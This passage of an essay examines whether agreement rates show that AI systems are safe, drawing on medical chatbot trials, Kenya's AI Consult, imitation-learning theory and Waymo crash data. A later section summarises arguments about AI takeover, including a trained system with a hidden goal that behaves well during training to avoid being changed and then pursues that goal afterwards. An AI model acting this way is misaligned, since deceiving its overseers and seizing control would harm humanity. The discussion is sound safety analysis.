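| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

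Participants also lost right answers that the models had given them. They included a relevant condition in their final answer only about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

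Comparing participants with the models alone probably exaggerates the loss. A list counted as a success if it included one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants kept theirs short. But the control group's lists were also short, and they were better. A more serious limitation is that nobody was ill. People in pain might panic, or they might describe their symptoms more carefully than people paid £2.25 to imagine them.

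Exam questions and simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. In several scenarios, the models answered more than 80% of exam questions on the relevant conditions correctly, while fewer than 20% of participants who used them gave a correct answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from the real participants.

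### Doctors with a language model

Doctors ought to do better, because they know which details matter and can recognise a good suggestion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports the best-known early trial of this, run in late 2023. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 92%, though the researchers had given it the full text of each case and a carefully written prompt.

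That result is now mainly of historical interest, because later trials found that doctors do benefit. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, Goh and his colleagues next tested decisions about treatment, and doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then tested two ways for doctors and the model to work together. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards. In both cases the AI also synthesised the two opinions. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone.

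The largest gap in a recent trial was between what the AI suggested and what doctors used. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) tested 101 American generalist physicians on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, which is where spreading specialist knowledge would help most. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

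The physicians scored higher with AI than without it, but lower than leading models working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their own ideas, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the plans they wrote or GPT-5.4's responses to them, because each had thought of things the other missed.

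The scoring may make the physicians look more careless than they were. They lost points for every appropriate action they didn't write down, including patient advice and follow-up appointments, which many doctors would provide without mentioning. For a patient whose doctor would otherwise have worked unaided, the comparison that matters is between doctors with AI and doctors without it, and in these newer trials the doctors with AI did better. Critics of AI in medicine tend to make too much of the fact that doctors with AI score below AI alone.

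But doctors can also follow bad advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of each recommendation did not solve the problem.

### Eye screening in Thailand

In these trials people worked on written cases, with time to think and all the information in front of them. Clinics are less orderly, as Google found when it took a program for detecting diabetic retinopathy to Thailand. The condition damages the retina, but doctors can usually prevent blindness if they catch it early. Nurses in Thai clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who might take weeks to reply. Google's program had matched specialists in laboratory tests and could answer within minutes.

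Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed the program's use in 11 clinics from late 2018 and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). The program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough. It then referred those patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when the eye looked healthy to a nurse. Slow internet connections held up the queue. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they feared that an unnecessary referral would mean a long journey and a missed day of work.

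Rejecting a blurry picture may be safer than guessing, so the program's high rejection rate was not simply a malfunction. But a laboratory test that uses only clear images doesn't measure how many patients will leave without an answer.

Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later reported better results in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). Among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, the program caught 91.4% of cases that threatened sight, while retina specialists who looked at the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. This is good evidence that people without a specialist nearby can get screening as accurate as a specialist's. Whether it saved anyone's sight depends on whether the 2,412 patients referred to a hospital got there and received treatment.

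### AI Consult in Kenya: errors and patients' health

Stronger evidence now comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Penda built AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks what the clinical officer types during a visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but can disagree with it.

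In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared 39,849 visits across the two groups. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

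Patients' health hardly differed between the two groups. On a follow-up call eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Penda then worked with outside researchers on a trial designed to measure patients' health. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, calls it one of the first randomised trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Such evidence has long been scarce. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries* (Ciecierski-Holmes, Singh and colleagues, 2022) found only ten evaluations of AI in real use in those countries up to 2021. Only one was a randomised trial, of a program in Malawi that read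 chest X-rays and led to earlier treatment for tuberculosis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the results of the Kenyan trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high.

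The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than the other, so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one extra.

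### Why fewer errors did not clearly help patients

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there was little room for improvement. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths.

Two weeks may also be too short for the harm from a missed diagnosis to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medicine, and the child may need surgery. If the officer had sent the child home, the child might have had no problems within 14 days.

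Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Penda had already learned that good advice is not enough, as MYCIN's developers had when they worked out why doctors would not use their program. The first version of Penda's tool required clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but at first clinicians who could see its red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as colleagues who could not. Penda then appointed respected clinicians to coach the others and told each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%,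 while it stayed at about 40% among clinicians without the tool. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The later trial added no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may partly explain its weaker results.

Some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13% when doctors graded the visits, but by 19% and 22% when two language models did. They suggest that Goodhart's law could explain the difference, because a language model had already checked the clinicians' notes. A clinician can clear a red alert by giving the patient a better treatment or by adding a sentence that justifies the original treatment.

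Even if the tool benefits patients only slightly, it may be worth its price. It cost about 4 US cents per patient to run, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents per patient lower with it. These figures exclude the cost of building the tool and persuading clinicians to use it.

### Do people keep their skills?

A tool can help people today and still leave them less able to work without it. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from Poland, where four centres began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the tool was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients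 before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The obvious explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the highlighting and searched less carefully without it. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, the study had no comparison centres that never adopted AI, and the doctors' workload rose sharply, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, of which 734 used AI. In those 734, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the unaided rate before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something besides lost skill, such as tiredness or a different mix of patients, probably contributed to the fall.

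A loss of skill matters more when people often have to work without the machine. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards in 34% with it and 22% without it. A hospital that uses AI in more than half of its colonoscopies finds adenomas in more of its patients than before. The hospital becomes worse off if the AI is usually unavailable, or if the AI starts making mistakes that doctors can no longer spot.

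Some workers seem to have learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised customer-support agents' productivity by 15%. They also looked at periods when software failures made its suggestions unavailable. Agents who had used the AI for some time still handled customers' problems faster than they had before they started using it, which suggests they had absorbed some of its advice. The least experienced agents gained the most from the AI. This is good evidence that knowledge spread, because the AI had learned from past conversations and tended to pass on what the company's best agents did.

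In Kenya, too, clinicians with AI Consult began to avoid mistakes before the tool could point them out. The share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without the tool. But the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the tool was less likely to flag, and nobody tested how they performed after the tool was taken away.

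### Pupils who practise with AI

Schools can test skill directly by setting an exam without AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school. In four maths lessons, some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version designed as a tutor, and some with only their books and notes. All then took an exam with no help.

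| | Score in practice, compared with no AI | Score in the exam, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, and they did not realise they had learned less. A teacher who looked only at practice scores would have concluded both versions were a great success.

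The tutor version gave hints instead of full solutions. Its instructions also contained the correct answers and the mistakes that pupils commonly make, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the hints and how much from better information. The tutor avoided the harm, but it didn't help pupils learn more than they would have from their books.

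In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor guided them through each problem step by step, using solutions their teachers had written. But the students took the test straight after the lesson, so the study does not show how much they remembered weeks later, and Harvard students may be unusually good at teaching themselves.

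In November 2026, Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 of them, about 3%, could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them. Neither use helped consistently, so a school can't assume that a product will work just because it explains things.

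The contrast fits the results from Turkey. A pupil who has to attempt the next step practises the skill the exam will test, while one who copies a solution practises asking for solutions. Both can hand in perfect homework, so checking it against the answer key will not distinguish them.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tried to test models for this distinction in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The benchmark credits a model for guiding a student's reasoning and marks it down for simply completing the task. Across all the areas tested, from learning to health and relationships, ten leading models behaved in the desirable way in 68.7% of evaluations designed to look for it, and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. However, the users were simulated, and Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients were a poor guide to what real people do.

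### Will better models and interfaces close the gap?

One objection to much of this evidence is that the models were old. The participants in Bean's study used models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the study's figures are not an estimate of how well people would do today.

But more accurate medical answers from the models would have made little difference on their own. The models' output already included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the prompt contained the full scenario. Increasing that to 100%, with the same share of right answers lost between model and participant, would have raised the participants' success rate only from about 34.5% to 36.4%. A much larger gain would require models to prompt people for the symptoms they leave out, and to explain which possibility matters most and what to do about it.

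Newer systems seem to be getting better at asking questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One let users lead the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before reaching a diagnosis. Accuracy was on average 28% higher with those four. Unlike Bean's participants, these users described their own symptoms. In a blinded comparison of 517 cases, the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses was more likely to include the right one than lists written by doctors who had read the same conversation.

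The doctors could not ask questions, so the study did not fairly compare a chatbot with a consultation. The "right" diagnosis was whatever participants said a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 of them reported one. The main limitation is that the researchers measured whether the chatbot found the right diagnosis, not whether users understood it or sought the right care. In Bean's study, more of the right answers were lost after the model mentioned them than before.

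Advice about urgency matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, but the evidence on how well recent systems give it conflicts. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health chatbot on 60 written cases and found that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the test had forced the chatbot to choose one of four options and stopped it from asking questions. They gave five recent models 17 scenarios, both in that format and as messages like those a patient would write, and the models did better with the patient-like messages. Neither study used real people, so neither could measure how often patients would leave out the vital symptom or ignore the advice.

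Better interfaces can also help professionals. Everett and colleagues raised doctors' accuracy by organising how the doctors and the AI exchanged opinions, and Penda made AI Consult more useful by having it run automatically. Even so, the physicians with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models available at the time, left out much of its good advice.

According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, with or without AI assistance, at five basic cognitive tasks. They expect it to work without a doctor in some areas by 2030.

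If they are right, removing the doctor would stop good recommendations from getting lost before they reach the treatment plan. This could help most in places with few doctors, where a patient's alternative is often no advice. But patients would still have to describe their symptoms, understand the answer and act on it, and Bean's participants had trouble with this. Medical schools would also have to decide whether to keep teaching those five tasks, since someone has to be able to tell when the machine is wrong.

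## Does agreement on most cases make a system safe?

An agreement rate counts every case equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose two diagnostic programs each handle 10,000 patients. The first disagrees with specialists in 200 cases, always over something trivial, such as whether a patient should come back in two weeks or three. The second disagrees in 100 cases, but in ten of those its advice would kill the patient. The second program has the higher agreement rate, 99% compared with 98%, so a hospital that chose by agreement rate would buy the more dangerous program.

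In principle, a tester can fix this by weighting the errors. The second program has 110 fewer trivial disagreements than the first but ten more deaths, so it is better only if a death matters less than 11 trivial disagreements. The tester can therefore reject the second program without putting a precise value on a life.

But weights help only if the fatal errors turn up in the test, and here they occur in one case in 1,000. A test on 638 cases, the size of the Manipal study of Watson for Oncology, would more likely than not include none. A tester would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester would also have to examine each mismatch, because an unsafe recommendation like Watson's would otherwise be counted the same as a harmless one. Testers can save effort by including more high-risk patients, such as people with severe bleeding, but this works only for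 dangers that somebody has thought of.

The blog post *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) argued that AI benchmarks mostly measure average performance, while a job like driving depends on the worst cases. Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. The best programs for reading handwritten digits misread about one in 1,000.

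That comparison exaggerates how rarely people make mistakes. As a commenter on the post objected, drivers make many wrong decisions and correct most of them with their next decision. The one in 10 billion figure is the rate at which mistakes go uncorrected and kill someone. A program could make fewer mistakes than a person and still be more dangerous if it was worse at correcting them.

### How copying errors add up

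Recovering from errors is a particular problem in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy recorded human behaviour. A driving program might learn from recordings of what drivers saw and how they steered, and its developers can measure how often it agrees with drivers in other recordings. But a person was steering in all of them, so the car is nearly always where a competent driver would have put it. When the program steers, its errors affect what it encounters next. If it drifts towards the kerb, it reaches a situation that the recordings hardly cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

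Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. If the program makes the wrong choice with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can be as high as about εT². This is because it has T chances to go wrong, and each mistake can lead to more mistakes on the steps that remain. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be only εT.

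*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple picture of the worst case, in which the program gets completely lost after its first mistake. The chance that this happens at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and the program then gets that step and all the remaining ones wrong. Adding up the possibilities gives these figures:

| Error rate per step (ε) | Steps (T) | Expected mistakes if each is independent | Expected mistakes if lost after the first | Bound (εT²) |
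|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, which rules nothing out because there are only 100 steps. A program that agrees with the expert 99% of the time on recordings could make 1 or 37 mistakes in 100 steps when it runs on its own. The agreement rate is the same in both cases because the recordings don't include the situations that follow a mistake.

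This matters much less for single decisions than for driving or for an AI agent that carries out a long task in many steps. A program's reading of one mammogram doesn't determine what the next one looks like.

### Asking the expert for corrections

The usual remedy is to collect examples of how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

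1. Train the program on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train the program again, and repeat from step 2.

DAgger was tested on a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The program learned to steer from laps driven by a person. Training on more of these laps did not improve it, because they were nearly all alike and seldom showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each.

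In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The program that simply copied it often got stuck against obstacles because its training data had no examples of how to get free, and DAgger added those examples.

The method also gives a better guarantee. If the program has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. Here u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3, an error rate of 1% over 100 steps adds at most 3 to the cost, whereas the earlier bound allowed 100.

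That improvement depends on an expert being able to repair the mistake. If the program drives off a cliff, the expert can't help, and u may be as large as T. Asking for corrections therefore helps least with the errors that matter most to safety. It also means letting an imperfect program act, which is harmless in a video game but could injure a patient in an operating theatre.

### Is the worst case likely?

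Later research suggests that plain copying sometimes works better than the original bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the copy's total shortfall relative to the expert can grow in proportion to T instead of T², even without corrections. For experts who always respond to the same situation in the same way, their result requires that the program can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, applies the same rule at every step, and learns with a severe penalty for giving a low probability to what the expert did. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap between the copies and the expert did not grow as the tasks got longer.

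The first condition is hard to meet when the expert is a person. A doctor notices that a patient looks frightened, and a driver remembers that a child ran behind a parked van, but the recording may include neither. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied tasks in which the learner can't observe everything, and found that plain copying got much worse as tasks got longer, while DAgger declined less. It suggests that the learner's inability to represent the expert is a deeper cause than a shortage of examples.

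The problem is worse for robots because they make continuous movements. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors grow exponentially in some of these tasks, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst case in which the error can grow as 2^T. Engineers can reduce the error by having the robot commit to several movements at a time. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that DAgger also remains a standard remedy.

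These results show what can happen, but not whether a particular robot or car will fail. A developer can find that out by letting the system act and counting its mistakes. The agreement rate on recordings can't replace this test.

### Would a good enough copy of a person be safe?

Some researchers argue that copying people well rules out at least the worst possible harm. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider an advanced system trained to imitate humans, and ask whether it would take total control over humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They think this very unlikely, for four reasons:

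1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. A system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

They then answer six objections, most of which describe a part of the system that has its own goal and takes over the system's behaviour.

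Two of the objections come from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The first is that predicting people well requires deciding what to think about. Whatever makes those decisions has the goal of accurate prediction and could pursue it better if it controlled humanity and all its computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part of the system has only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it has no reason to seek power in the outside world. Yudkowsky's second objection is that a system able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan, and a planner will discover that power is useful. Cohen and Hutter reply that imitating people takes only ordinary, rather lazy human planning, and that a plan the system works out internally does nothing until something carries it out, for example by sending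 the emails it calls for.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler description of what people do than "achieve X as a human would". A system might learn the simpler rule and then pursue X without limit. Cohen and Hutter object that even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. A system capable of taking over the world should be able to distinguish the two.

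The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a text imitator that comes to treat its own output as a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues it by taking over. Cohen and Hutter point out that this would probably happen only if someone set up the story deliberately. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author. Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so the character's plan would work only in the story.

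Paul Christiano objects that a good predictor considers many possible explanations of its data, including one in which intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting it. These beings would send correct data for now so that they could later slip in a harmful "mistake" that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation without the beings fits the same data and is simpler.

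The last objection bears most directly on agreement tests. In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a trained system might contain a part with its own long-term goal. That part would behave well during training to avoid being changed and pursue its goal only afterwards, so the system could agree with people in every test. Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involved reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a high reward, and that the paper presented this only as a possibility. They add that nothing in an imitator's training would lead the hidden part to believe in a world that continues after the next adjustment. They also argue that its only useful job during training would be to approve the imitation, which "a rock could do", so further training would probably gradually remove it. They hold this last point less firmly because it depends on how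 the system is built.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, that an advanced imitator will imitate well. It has to do so even in situations with no human examples. No recording shows what an ordinary person would do if they could make a million copies of themselves or read all of a company's messages at once. In the racing game, more recordings of good driving did not teach the program what to do at the edge of the track.

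However, a bad imitation isn't necessarily dangerous. The kart that made mistakes fell off the track, but taking over the world would require a long series of competent steps that no human has ever demonstrated, and random copying errors are unlikely to produce such a series. This argument is fairly convincing for a system that only imitates, but less so for one that could work out the steps for itself.

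Few leading systems only imitate people. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, and then usually train it further with rewards, such as the scores of a reward model. This favours whatever earns a high score, whether or not a person would have done it. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, and they think these agents do pose a serious risk of extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the general worry as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any specified goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, though they take no side on whether it is true. How much protection imitation still offers after reward training probably depends on how far that training has moved the model away from human behaviour, which an agreement rate does not measure.

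Avoiding extinction is also a low standard. A perfect copy of people would commit fraud and drive drunk as often as people do.

### Reference drivers

For that reason, regulators tend to ask that self-driving cars be as safe as a good driver, not that they drive like a typical one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for them to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". United Nations rules on automated lane-keeping use a similar reference driver to decide which collisions a system should be able to avoid. The car has to avoid the crashes that this driver would avoid, but it doesn't have to steer or brake in the same way.

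Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses its own reference driver in tests before release. This driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), is sober and already looking at the hazard. Real drivers are not always in that state, so the standard is demanding. But it can be applied only to reconstructed or simulated conflicts. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile.

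In one of these studies, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product, and the results depend on assumptions about how the other people would have reacted.

### Miles per disengagement

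For years, the most widely quoted figure for self-driving cars was miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the software hands control to the human safety driver during a test, or when the driver takes it. California required companies to report disengagements, and journalists used the reports to rank them.

The disengagement rate is close to an agreement metric, since many disengagements happen because the safety driver disagreed with what the car was doing. It has the same weakness, because it counts a needless intervention and a narrowly avoided death as one event each. Suppose one company's cars disengage every 10,000 miles, and one disengagement in ten would otherwise have ended in a crash. Another company's cars disengage every 1,000 miles, but only one disengagement in 1,000 would have ended in a crash. Without safety drivers, the first company's cars would crash every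 100,000 miles and the second's every million, even though the second company's disengagement rate is ten times worse.

A company can also easily improve the figure without improving the software, by testing on quiet roads or telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer makes the test more dangerous. The figure also can't be measured in a car without a safety driver, because nobody is there to take over.

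### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Counting deaths avoids these problems, but deaths are rare. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's best-known figure. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be:

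e^(−1.09 × m / 100 million)

This falls to 5% when m is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Small improvements take much longer to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) puts RAND's figure at 5 billion miles for a fleet that is 20% safer than people, compared with 5 billion for a 50% improvement in Volvo's model and 30 billion for 99.9% in Mobileye's. The paper criticises all three models for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. RAND's figure of 275 million miles doesn't have this problem because the formula above uses the exact chance of seeing no deaths.

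Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove a car safe before its release. That still holds for deaths, but injury crashes are far more common, so a company can learn a lot from them much sooner. If human drivers have 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would show that a fleet does better.

### Waymo's crash record

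Waymo has now driven far enough to make that comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. The company compares their crashes with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
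| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Luck can't explain a difference this large. With three serious crashes observed, the expected number is unlikely to be above nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than for human drivers.

The choice of comparison could affect the result more than chance does. Waymo raised the human figure for injuries because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human drivers also include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average, they would still have had 29 over this distance, compared with Waymo's three. The average is the right benchmark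 for estimating how many injuries the cars have prevented if they replaced ordinary driving, but it is too easy if most passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver.

Independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, which examined about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars drove from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though its cars had driven few miles there.

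The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported, and they relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. But the institute's figure for injuries is close to Waymo's own, although the two figures come from different methods and periods.

A car that matched the average driver in every situation would have had about 58 serious crashes, whereas Waymo's cars had three. Waymo attributes part of this difference to avoiding things people do wrong, such as speeding and driving while distracted. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of those that remain. The other driver was probably at fault in many of these, since IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human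 drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### Where the crash record stops

Deaths are still too rare to judge separately. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so even zero deaths would be only just convincing evidence of a lower death rate. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage insufficient. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but a system could in principle prevent many ordinary crashes and still have a rare, deadly fault.

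The figures also cover only the conditions in which the cars have driven. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and none of the areas gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. A different kind of road could be as unfamiliar to the software as the edge of the track was to the kart.

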